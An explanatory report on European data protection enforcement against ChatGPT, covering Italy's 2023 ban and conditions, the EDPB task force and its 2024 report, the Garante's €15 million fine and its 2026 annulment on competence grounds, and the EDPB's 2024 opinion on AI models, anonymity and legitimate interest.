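# Italy's 2023 ChatGPT block and the European response: the task force, the opinion on AI models and the fate of the cases

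## Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT and the European task force

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for four weeks. ThePrint noted that Italy was the first Western European country to curb the chatbot. On 13 April, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together to keep data protection law consistent, set up a task force on ChatGPT. The European response raised three separate questions that turned out to have different answers: whether the authorities could change what OpenAI did, whether they could state general rules for AI, and whether their binding decisions would hold up in court.

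### The law and who enforces it

The order rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of personal data, which has applied since 2018. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if it is public, such as a name on a sports club's website. The duties fall on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how to process the data. A controller needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 for everything it does with personal data. Three come up in the ChatGPT case: the person's consent, the performance of a contract with that person, and legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent if it is necessary for a lawful interest that people's rights do not override.

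A controller must also tell people what it does with their data, keep the data accurate, build in safeguards from the start and report most breaches to the authority within 72 hours. People can demand a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the data erased. They can also object to processing based on legitimate interest.

Each EU country has an independent data protection authority (legally, a "supervisory authority") to enforce these duties. Under Article 58, an authority can demand information, order a controller to make its processing comply with the law, and temporarily or permanently limit or ban processing. It can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

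The one-stop-shop is meant to keep a company active across Europe from facing all of these authorities at once. A controller established in the EU answers for cross-border processing to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. For many large technology companies this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (the Irish DPC). The Tribunale di Roma, the Rome court that later ruled on the OpenAI case, set out the mechanism from Articles 55, 56 and 60 of the regulation. The controller deals only with the lead authority, which takes the binding decisions but has to involve the other authorities concerned. If they object to its draft and the two sides can't agree, the EDPB settles the dispute.

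When ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. The GDPR still applied, because it also covers companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU, but there was no lead authority, and every national authority could act on its own territory. OpenAI told the Rome court that it had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. The Irish DPC formally recognised that subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024, so for more than a year the Garante could proceed without another authority's agreement.

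### The breach and the order of 30 March

On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library for the cache that held user information. The bug may also have exposed payment information of 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were active during one nine-hour window, according to TechRadar's *When ChatGPT went down it might have taken your credit card details*. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed its inquiry, lists names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards as the data at risk.

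The Garante learned of the breach from the press, opened an inquiry on its own initiative and issued urgent order no. 112 ten days after the breach. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) summarises the order's four grounds. OpenAI gave no proper notice to users or to the other people whose data it had collected. It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. ChatGPT's output about people was not always accurate. OpenAI also had no means of checking users' ages, although its terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, so children could receive answers unsuited to their development.

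The breach drew the Garante's attention to ChatGPT, but it is not among the four. The order concerned how the service normally worked, and most of it would have applied to any chatbot that a company had trained on text from the web.

The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases. Such a measure lapses unless the board ratifies it within thirty days, and the board did so on 8 April. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done. It temporarily limited processing under Article 58(2)(f), and OpenAI complied by blocking Italian users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). The block stopped the intake of new conversations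 from Italian users but could not remove what the models had already learned about Italians from the web, and nobody proposed switching the models off elsewhere.

### The conditions of 11 April and the return of the service

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting, and its managers met the board by video on 5 April. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the ban. The Garante responded with order no. 114 of 11 April. The board that adopted it consisted of Pasquale Stanzione (president), Ginevra Cerrina Feroni (vice-president), Agostino Ghiglia and Guido Scorza. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The table lists them alongside the Garante's later summary of what OpenAI reported back.

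| Condition in order no. 114 | Deadline (2023) | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A notice telling users and non-users how training uses their data | 30 April | A privacy policy and help pages on training |
| 2. A tool for objecting to the use of data from third parties, open to non-users | 30 April | A form and an email address for objection and erasure |
| 3. A tool for correcting false output about a person or, where correction is technically impossible, erasing the data | 30 April | Further research on correction; requests by email or the same form |
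| 4. A link to the notice before sign-up, and at first return for existing users | 30 April | Links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages; a pop-up window for existing users |
| 5. No more reliance on contract for training on users' data; consent or legitimate interest instead | 30 April | Legitimate interest |
| 6. An opt-out from training for users, if OpenAI chose legitimate interest | 30 April | An opt-out form |
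| 7. An age gate to shut out minors by the age they declare | 30 April | Refusal under 13; from 13 to 17, a statement that a parent had consented |
| 8. A plan for real age verification, with a start by 30 September | 31 May | Five options in May; an outside verification company in September |
| 9. An information campaign in the Italian mass media, on terms agreed with the Garante | 15 May | A newspaper interview, newspaper notices, a web page and a planned video |

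Order no. 114 suspended the ban on ChatGPT only from the day OpenAI met the first seven conditions, according to the Garante's press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023). The service returned on Friday 28 April, two days before the deadline, as ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that day. Later summaries, including the one in the Rome judgment, describe the ban simply as suspended on 11 April, which can wrongly suggest that Italians regained access that week.

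Within a month, an order from one national authority had changed the service in Italy and beyond. The Garante had asked for tools for people connecting from Italy "at least". Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* describes an opt-out form for all European users. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI also gave some of the new information to people outside Europe.

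Some of the changes did less than the list suggests. ThePrint reported that the objection form required people to supply detailed personal information, including prompts that showed ChatGPT processing their data. OpenAI offered erasure and more research, but built no tool for correcting what the chatbot produced about a person. The age gate relied on the ages users stated. It also admitted teenagers who declared that they had a parent's consent, although the wording of condition 7 would have excluded everyone under 18. The Garante accepted the changes as enough for the service to return and praised the company's "steps forward", but announced that its inquiry would continue.

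The Garante's order no. 114 did not settle the hardest question, whether OpenAI had a legal basis for gathering people's names and words from the web, which had been the second ground of the ban. For these people, who far outnumbered ChatGPT's users, the order required a notice, a way to object, and correction or erasure. Condition 5 dealt only with users' data, and even there the Garante let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest as its legal basis and reserved the right to examine that choice later.

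OpenAI and the Garante exchanged letters about the last two conditions for months. On 15 May OpenAI pointed to an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in *La Repubblica*, and to paid notices in that paper and *La Stampa*. Three days later the Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered messages on national television and radio. In June the Garante judged that the newspaper and television plans fell below expectations, and it refused to let its logo be used. The dispute later became one of the grounds for the €15 million fine that the Garante imposed in November 2024 and the Rome court annulled in March 2026.

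Age verification went more smoothly. In May OpenAI proposed five possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system, credit card checks and AI, and noted that Europe had no agreed position on age verification. The Garante replied that the choice was up to the company. In September OpenAI chose Yoti, a firm that checks identity documents or estimates age from a selfie. Yoti's estimates have an average error of 1.79 years, and it passes none of the data to OpenAI.

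### A task force without powers of decision

The other European authorities discussed the ban while it was still in force, at the EDPB's plenary meeting of 13 April, under "any other business". According to the minutes, the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), the Italian authority reported on its actions and the members discussed the need for consistent enforcement. They then decided to set up a task force, open to interested authorities, "to exchange information and to foster cooperation on possible enforcement actions" about ChatGPT. They also agreed to prepare a mandate on generative AI for one of the EDPB's standing expert groups, so that work on the technology in general would not depend on the OpenAI cases.

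The main item on that day's agenda was a binding decision on the transfer of Facebook data to the United States. The members adopted it with 27 EU members in favour and one abstaining, and the Irish authority had to follow it. The EDPB could issue the decision because Meta, Facebook's owner, had a lead authority in Ireland, and other authorities had objected to that authority's draft. The ChatGPT task force had no binding decision to rely on, because OpenAI had no lead authority and so there was no draft to dispute. The announcement by the EDPB (2023) therefore left enforcement with the national authorities. Reuters' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023) called the step a potentially important one towards a common policy on AI. That was a fair hope, but the minutes contain no commitment to such a policy.

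The task force had no more detailed terms than these for nine months. On 16 January 2024 the EDPB specified the mandate and decided to publish interim results. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) lists three tasks: to exchange information about dealings with OpenAI and ongoing enforcement, to help coordinate what the authorities said in public, and to quickly list the issues that needed a common approach. Some press reports mistake this date for the task force's creation. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Shouldn’t Train on Social Media Profiles, EU Warns* (2024), for example, states that the EDPB created it "in January".

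### The report of May 2024

The task force's report, dated 23 May 2024, covers investigations from November 2022 to February 2024, the period before OpenAI had a lead authority. Much of it concerns the legal basis for training, which order no. 114 had left open.

The task force first split the processing into five stages, each of which a controller has to justify. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a law firm's summary, lists them as collecting training data, preparing the data, training the model, exchanging prompts and outputs, and training further on the prompts. The split is useful because the stages affect different people. Most people whose data are used in the first three stages have no dealings with OpenAI and no reason to expect any, whereas the last two mainly involve people who chose to use the chatbot and anyone they write about.

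OpenAI relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis for web scraping, the automated collection of pages from the internet. The task force neither approved nor rejected this. It restated that a controller must name a lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned. Safeguards play a "special role" in the weighing because they reduce the effect on people and can shift the balance in the controller's favour, but the controller has to prove that they work.

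The task force's examples of safeguards, quoted in 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, are precise criteria for what to collect, the exclusion of certain categories of data or certain sources "such as public social media profiles", and measures to delete or anonymise personal data before training. The report lists excluding social media as one example among several, though Bloomberg Law's headline presented it as perhaps ChatGPT's best chance of complying. OpenAI could claim to do some of this already. In May 2023 it told the Garante that it left out websites with large volumes of personal data, took nothing from the dark web and used software to remove personal information when refining its models. The task force did not say how much filtering would be enough.

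**Sensitive data.** Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data on matters such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A controller that processes them needs one of a short list of exceptions as well as a legal basis. One exception that might cover scraped web pages is for data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the task force read it narrowly. As the law firm Philip Lee explains, it is not enough that anyone can open a page; the controller has to establish that the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. The task force also conceded that nobody can examine scraped data case by case at this scale. It proposed filtering out sensitive categories during collection and deleting what remains immediately afterwards. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) quotes this passage for academics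 who scrape. Filtering reduces the problem, but with billions of pages some sensitive data will slip through, and the controller still needs an exception for them.

Under the fairness principle, a controller may not pass its own responsibilities on to the people whose data it handles. OpenAI therefore could not escape liability through a clause in its terms that made users responsible for what they typed. It remains responsible when users enter personal data, as they predictably do.

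The task force treated transparency differently for people whose data OpenAI scraped from the web and for ChatGPT users. A company that scrapes the web usually cannot notify everyone whose data it collects, and Article 14(5)(b) of the GDPR exempts a controller from individual notice where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The task force thought OpenAI might be able to use this exemption if it met the conditions. Users are easy to reach, and OpenAI has to tell them that it may train on their prompts.

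The task force came closest to finding a breach on accuracy. ChatGPT generates text by probability, so it can produce false statements about real people, and readers are likely to take them for fact. The task force said OpenAI should tell users that the output may be "biased or made up". But Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) quotes it as saying that such warnings are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". The task force did not explain what would be sufficient. With the technology of the time, it is hard to see what could have been, except a chatbot that declined to talk about private individuals.

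The task force called it "imperative" that people can exercise their rights easily, and it expected OpenAI to keep improving the ways they can do so. It noted that the company steered people towards erasure when correction was not technically feasible. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* concludes that a person may be able to stop ChatGPT from repeating a falsehood but not to have it corrected. Condition 3 of the Italian order had allowed erasure as a fallback a year earlier.

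An annex contains a common questionnaire for the authorities to use in their dealings with OpenAI. It was perhaps the most practical result of the exercise, since authorities that ask the same questions can compare the answers. William Fry recommended it to other companies as a checklist.

The task force presented all of this as "preliminary views", so its report had very little legal force. The report was not one of the EDPB's formal instruments, which include guidelines, opinions such as the one on AI models that it adopted later in 2024, and binding decisions of the kind it took against Meta. Each authority remained free to reach a different conclusion on the evidence in its own case, no court had to follow the report, and OpenAI had no duty to change anything because of it. The report could still have influence in practice. Global Relay mentions reports that several national authorities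 had been waiting for the task force to finish before they went further with their own cases.

### From ChatGPT to AI enforcement in general

In February 2025 the EDPB extended the task force's remit from ChatGPT to the enforcement of data protection law against AI in general. It announced the change after its plenary meeting, and Foo (2025) reported it for Reuters. The extension was a response to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had just become popular in Europe. In its minutes, the EDPB (2025) named the task force as the forum for coordination on DeepSeek and mentioned complaints by the privacy group NOYB about transfers of personal data to controllers in China.

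At the same meeting the members decided to create a quick response team for urgent and sensitive matters, and in March 2025 a rapporteur presented a proposal for it, according to the EDPB (2025) minutes. Speed had been the difficulty in 2023, when the Garante acted first and the other authorities discussed it two weeks later. The team was to coordinate closely "without entailing any limitation on the powers" of the national authorities to act, so an authority could still move alone.

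## Inquiries in other countries, the Italian fine and the transfer to Ireland

In the spring of 2023 the Spanish and French data protection authorities and those of several German states began to investigate ChatGPT, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The French authority had received at least five complaints. Poland's authority took up a complaint from Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, about false biographical details in ChatGPT's answers. In the Netherlands, a user complained in October 2023 about OpenAI's response to a request for their data. NOYB filed a complaint in Austria in April 2024 about the accuracy of ChatGPT's output, and another in Norway in 2025 over false statements about a person.

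By March 2026 the Garante was the only authority that had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, from November 2022 to March 2023. Theodore Christakis, the law professor who wrote the Cross-Border Data Forum article, recalled an official from another authority saying on a call shortly after the Italian fine that its own OpenAI decision was ready and would appear "imminently". That decision never appeared, and Christakis thought that OpenAI's move to Ireland might have absorbed or frozen several of the national inquiries.

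### How the cases moved to Dublin

The turning point came when the Irish DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, almost eleven months after the company had incorporated it. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that incorporation creates a company, whereas an establishment under the GDPR requires real activity through stable arrangements. From 15 February 2024, ChatGPT's European users contracted with OpenAI Ireland.

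OpenAI had treated the Irish DPC as its authority much earlier. It reported the breach of 20 March 2023 to the DPC on 23 March, within the 72-hour limit but a day before the subsidiary existed. It later told the Garante it had assumed in good faith that the DPC would inform the other authorities. The Garante replied that a company without an EU establishment has to notify the authority in every country whose residents are affected, and 440 of the affected users were Italian.

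After the recognition, other authorities sent their OpenAI files to Dublin. The EDPB's task force had said in its May 2024 report that pending cases about continuing infringements "should be transferred" to the lead authority. The Tribunale di Roma later relied on documents from OpenAI showing that other authorities had given up their cases, but the judge did not name those authorities.

The Garante kept part of its case. It had served formal charges on OpenAI on 26 January 2024, twenty days before the recognition, and it received a written defence in March and held a hearing in April. It then left to the Irish DPC the alleged infringements that were still going on when OpenAI became established in Ireland, and kept those completed before then, because no lead authority had existed at the time.

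### The €15 million decision

The Garante adopted decision no. 755 on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. The table shows how it dealt with each charge it upheld or sent to Ireland.

| Charge | Completed, according to the Garante | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to report the March breach to the Garante | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| No proof of a chosen legal basis for training before launch | 30 November 2022 | Part of a joint fine of €9 million |
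| Inadequate information for users and non-users | 30 November 2022 | Part of the same €9 million |
| No age verification | 30 November 2022 | Part of the same €9 million |
| Failure to run the media campaign as ordered | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |
| Inaccurate output about people | Continuing | Sent to Ireland |
| Whether legitimate interest is a valid basis for training | Continuing | Sent to Ireland |

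OpenAI argued that the GDPR did not apply on the day of the launch because it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview, and European law became relevant only once people in the EU discovered the service and used it. The Garante rejected this argument because the GDPR applies when a company intends to offer a service to people in the EU, and OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use product online for the whole world. The Garante also pointed out that OpenAI's lawyers began work on the GDPR paperwork on 11 January 2023, about six weeks after the launch.

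The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis before it launched ChatGPT. The company's first draft assessment of its legitimate interest dated from 24 February 2023, nearly three months after the launch. This finding is narrower than some summaries suggest. The Cross-Border Data Forum article, for example, describes it as a finding that OpenAI trained ChatGPT "without an adequate legal basis". The Garante left it to the Irish DPC to decide whether legitimate interest can justify training on people's data at all, so the decision that closed the Italian case did not settle the hardest question raised by the 2023 ban.

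On transparency, the Garante examined the privacy policy that was online on 30 March 2023. The policy was in English only, and new users saw the link too late to read it before entering their data. It described the use of conversations for training in general terms, such as improving the service, and contained no information for people who did not use ChatGPT about how their data was used. OpenAI replied that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and notices about its work since 2016. The Garante saw no reason why an ordinary person would have looked for them, particularly someone who had never used ChatGPT.

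The age finding rested partly on contract law. OpenAI's terms required users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission, but the company did not check that they had it, so it could not show its contracts with them were valid. The Garante dropped a related charge under the GDPR's rule on children's consent because OpenAI relied on contract rather than consent to provide the service.

The Garante based the fine on OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, about €948 million. The fine came to 1.58 per cent of that turnover, and the maximum for the more serious infringements was 4 per cent. The Garante counted 1.8 million monthly Italian users in March 2023 as affected, along with, potentially, everyone in Italy with information about them on the web. It judged OpenAI grossly negligent for launching a worldwide service without even minimal compliance measures, but gave the company credit for the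 changes it made after the 2023 orders. The failed media campaign accounted for more than a third of the fine.

The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content the Garante would approve in advance. The campaign had to explain how ChatGPT worked, how OpenAI collected data for training, and how people could object or have their data erased. The Garante had never before used this power, which comes from Italy's own data protection code. OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within sixty days, but it went to court.

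The decision's dating of the infringements was a weak point. The Garante treated the failures on legal basis, transparency and age checks as complete on the day of the launch, but when it assessed their seriousness, it described them as lasting from 30 November 2022 to 30 March 2023. Under the definition the Garante itself had taken from the European Court of Human Rights, an omission that lasts for a certain period is a continuing infringement. It would have been simpler to argue that these failures, whatever their type, had ended well before February 2024. OpenAI challenged the classification in its second ground of appeal.

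### The Rome judgment

The Rome court suspended the fine on 21 March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full €15 million. The appeal automatically suspended the order to run a campaign. On 18 March 2026, a single judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the whole decision in judgment no. 4153/2026. Her full reasons became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land.

OpenAI had raised ten grounds. Two disputed the Garante's competence, one disputed that the GDPR applied from the launch date, five contested the individual findings, and the last two challenged the fine and the campaign. The judge accepted the first ground, on the division of competence between national authorities, and left the other nine undecided. She therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI broke the GDPR.

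The GDPR has no rule for a company that acquires an EU establishment during a case, so the judge turned to the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), adopted at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. She acknowledged that the opinion is not a primary source of EU law but treated it as an authoritative guide for courts and authorities. Under the opinion, a company that creates an establishment during a procedure can benefit from the one-stop-shop from then on, and "every pending proceeding" goes to the authority of the country where the establishment is. The Tribunale di Roma therefore held that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but should have handed it over after 15 February.

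The Garante's main defence was that the opinion covered only continuing infringements. But the EDPB had written that the questions before it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature", and the judge reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". She read the EDPB as saying that a change of establishment is more likely to affect a case about a continuing infringement, but can also affect one about a completed infringement if the authority has not yet decided it.

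Competence can therefore move to another country until the authority reaches its final decision, but a later change of establishment makes no difference. The Garante decided in November 2024, more than eight months after the Irish recognition. On this reasoning, the fine would have survived the challenge to competence if the Garante had adopted it by early February 2024.

The judge also gave practical reasons for a fixed cut-off. If competence depended on the type of infringement, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew whether the authority was entitled to act. Different authorities could also end up with parts of the same case, as had happened here. The Garante's difficulty in dating the infringements gives this argument some support.

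The Garante also argued that the rules in force at the time of an infringement should determine who may punish it. The judge answered that the rules had not changed, only OpenAI's circumstances. She then found that the fine fell under none of the exceptions that allow an authority other than the lead to act, which cover matters that affect only one country, urgent provisional measures, and cases that the lead authority decides not to handle. Under the exception for urgent measures, a national authority can still order a temporary stop, much as the Garante did in March 2023, even if the company's lead authority is in another country.

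### Did Ireland gain what Italy lost?

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape*, object that the judge explained how the Garante lost competence over completed infringements but not how the Irish DPC could have gained it. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment on its territory, and OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT. If Ireland cannot act on the launch period, no authority can, because the others have lost their competence. They give the example of DeepSeek, which about a dozen authorities were investigating without a lead authority. If an EU establishment of DeepSeek were recognised a month before one of them issued a fine, that fine and every other pending one would fall.

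The GDPR's wording gives this objection some support. The one-stop-shop applies to "cross-border processing", and the definition that the judge quoted covers only processing in the context of the activities of at least one establishment in the EU. OpenAI's processing at the launch did not meet that condition. The judge did not apply the definition to that period, perhaps because the Garante itself had called the processing cross-border, reasoning that it could affect people in several countries.

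The EDPB's reason for the word "mainly" also fits the Garante's reading better than the judge allowed. The EDPB said that an infringement has to last for some time for a change of establishment to intervene. That is true only if the change has to happen during the infringement. If it only had to happen during the investigation, the infringement could have lasted a single day, since an authority can spend years investigating it. The EDPB probably had in mind companies that moved while the infringement was still going on.

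Even so, the gap is a risk rather than an established result. Under the same passage of the opinion, the first authority loses the case and the new one "will become" the lead authority and continue the proceeding. The first authority's acts also remain valid under the opinion, and the new authority can use its evidence. If the judge was right to apply the opinion to completed infringements, she had a basis for saying that Ireland gained jurisdiction over them. But Italy's loss of jurisdiction and Ireland's gain of it both rest on the opinion, which does not bind the courts. A company fined in Dublin for its conduct before it came to Ireland could raise the same objection as Christakis and Monga, who suggest that the Court of Justice of the EU may have to settle the point.

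PPC Land goes further and describes the ruling as a playbook for foreign companies, which can launch without an EU establishment, receive the first orders and then set up in the country whose authority they prefer before anyone reaches a final decision. The EDPB had anticipated this kind of forum shopping, and it requires a company to prove that its establishment is real and made "with a lasting purpose". That rules out a letterbox office, but not a genuine subsidiary opened at a convenient moment. Many critics of Ireland's enforcement record worry about where such cases end up. PPC Land cites NOYB's figure that the Irish DPC has collected only 0.6 per cent of its fines on large technology companies, although billions are still under appeal.

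The Rome judgment is a first-instance ruling, and the Garante could challenge it before the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. In June 2026 PPC Land still described an appeal as possible. After the judgment, the Garante took decision no. 755 off its website, with a notice calling the removal temporary.

### A Dutch complaint in Dublin

No one disputes the Irish Data Protection Commission's (DPC) competence over continuing matters, and the Dutch complaint is an example of how it has used that competence. On 17 June 2023 the user asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used to train any model, the legal basis for that use, and the names of the third parties that had supplied or received their data. Unsatisfied with the answer, they complained to the Dutch authority on 4 October. The DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes what followed.

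The Dutch authority transferred the complaint on 2 April 2024, and the Irish DPC wrote to OpenAI about it on 25 September. The DPC considered the case suitable for an amicable settlement, which Irish law allows it to arrange before it investigates. In October OpenAI gave the user a copy of the personal data it held, with general information about training and data retention. The user replied the next day that they were still dissatisfied and objected to the use of their data for training, including data about them that search engines could find.

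OpenAI's answer of 4 November shows that people may learn little about their personal data in training sets by using the right of access. The company said its training data is unstructured and has no index of people, so it cannot retrieve everything about a person. It can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that will miss other mentions. It searched for the user's verified email address and found nothing. It also promised to filter the user's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

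The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) then asked the user to say by a set date if they were not satisfied. It heard nothing more and treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn, as Irish law permits. It closed the file on 9 May 2025, nearly 23 months after the original request. The user had obtained a promise about future training. But the DPC recorded the complaint as resolved "in its entirety" without deciding whether searching for one email address is enough to answer a request for all the personal data used in training.

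## The 2024 European opinion on AI models and personal data

In September 2024, while it was still handling the Dutch complaint about ChatGPT, the Irish DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models in general. The request covered whether legitimate interest can justify training on people's data, which the OpenAI cases had left open. But Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had prompted the request.

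### Meta's pause and the Irish request

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC, its lead authority, that it wanted to train its language model on data from adult users in Europe. On 10 June it announced that training would start on 26 June. The DPC raised concerns, and a German consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent Meta a formal warning. Meta then postponed the training, citing feedback from regulators. The association later went to court. This account comes from the Higher Regional Court of Cologne's judgment, which the association has published.

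The DPC sent its request on 4 September, telling the EDPB that the national authorities had no harmonised position. It asked whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous, how a controller can show that legitimate interest is a suitable legal basis for developing and later using a model, and what follows if the training was unlawful. The EDPB answered on 17 December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

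Article 64(2) of the GDPR lets any authority, the EDPB's chair or the European Commission request an opinion on a matter of general application. The EDPB addresses the opinion to the authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it in their investigations. If an authority does not follow it, Article 65 allows another authority concerned or the Commission to bring the matter to the EDPB for a binding decision. The opinion therefore carries more weight than the ChatGPT task force's preliminary views of May 2024, but it creates no new duties for companies and does not rule on Meta or OpenAI.

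The EDPB left several parts of the GDPR out of its analysis: the ban on processing sensitive data, the rules on automated decisions, the reuse of data for a new purpose, impact assessments and data protection by design. The ban on processing sensitive data is the most important omission. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item makes processing the whole set unlawful unless an exception applies. Almost any large training set contains such an item, so a developer could pass every test in the opinion and still break the law.

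### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model. A company needs no legal basis for the model itself, and nobody can require it to erase their data from the model. The law still covers the earlier training and any personal data that users type in later.

The EDPB concluded that a trained model is not always anonymous. Models designed to reproduce personal data, such as one tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it, can never count as anonymous. Most language models are harder to judge. They consist of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well, and contain no list of records about people. But research has shown that attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model, and that ordinary users can come across it by accident.

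For a model of this kind to be anonymous, the likelihood of somebody extracting personal data directly from it must be insignificant for every person in the training data, and so must the likelihood of somebody obtaining such data by querying it, intentionally or not. An authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the technology available. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to withstand more attacks than one that only a company's own staff can access. A filter on a chatbot's answers can reduce the risk from queries, but it does not protect against somebody who has the model itself.

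The developer has to supply the evidence. The EDPB listed what authorities can look for, without making any item compulsory or conclusive.

| Evidence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Design | Choice of sources; removal of personal data before training; methods such as differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one person's data |
| Review | Internal or external audits; reports of code reviews |
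| Testing | Attempts to make the model repeat its training data, to reconstruct that data, or to find out whether a given person's data was in it |
| Documentation | Impact assessments; advice from the data protection officer; the ratio of training data to parameters; who tested the model, how, and with what results |

A successful test shows only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. If an authority cannot confirm that the measures were effective, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

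This answer contradicted Hamburg's data protection authority, which had argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. The authority reasoned that a model breaks text into fragments, called tokens, and keeps only mathematical relations between them. On this view, people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model. The EDPB agreed that parameters can differ from the original data, but held that encoded information still relates to a person if someone can extract it.

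The Hamburg view fits much of what a model learns, because a detail that appears once in an enormous training set will probably never reappear unchanged. It is hard to defend for text that a model has memorised. In November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich ruled in a copyright case about song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters. According to the headnotes on Gesetze Bayern (2025), the operators are liable for infringing output. The case did not concern the GDPR, and an appeal followed, but if a model's parameters can contain song lyrics, they can also contain a person's name and address.

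### The effect of *EDPS v SRB*

On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice complicated the question by holding in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on whether each has realistic means of identifying the people concerned. The SRB, the EU's authority for failing banks, had sent a consultancy comments labelled with codes instead of names. The SRB still had to tell the commenters about the transfer, because it held the comments as personal data.

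The judgment may help companies that use a model somebody else trained. They usually have no copy of the training data, and could argue that the model is anonymous in their hands even if it is not in the developer's. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft adopted on 7 July 2026, limits this argument. If a company is reasonably likely to pass data on to somebody who may be able to identify people, the data are personal for that company too. A contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal prohibition, so a developer that publishes a model could not rely on its licence terms alone. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification quicker and cheaper.

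The draft has three criteria for anonymous data. No record may be unique to one person, nobody may be able to link the data to other data about the same person, and nobody may be able to draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about someone. The third criterion is the most relevant to AI models because a user can prompt a model with what they already know about a person to learn something new about that person.

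The EDPB suggests a comparison to check where such an inference comes from. In John Smith's case, a developer would compare a model trained on all its data with a version trained without any records about him. If both versions support the same inference about him, it comes from general patterns in the population. If only the first does, the inference relies on his data, and the model fails the criterion. A failure calls for further analysis but does not automatically make the model personal data. Retraining a large model for each person would be far too expensive, so developers would have to work with samples or approximations.

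### Legitimate interest and the Meta case

The EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and using AI models if the controller passes the usual three-step test. Meta's revised plan was an early trial of that approach.

After the opinion, Meta brought the DPC new proposals. The DPC consulted the other authorities and made further recommendations, and Meta added safeguards, including a right to object and measures to de-identify the data. The DPC did not prohibit the training but told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether the safeguards were working. On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training on 27 May, using adults' public content on Facebook and Instagram and their conversations with its AI. On 12 May the Verbraucherzentrale applied for an injunction against the use of the public content. After a summary examination, the Cologne court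 rejected the application on 23 May.

A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB had given a conversational assistant as an example. Meta described an assistant that would answer questions, help plan holidays and draft texts, with knowledge of regional customs. The court accepted this because a commercial interest is enough.

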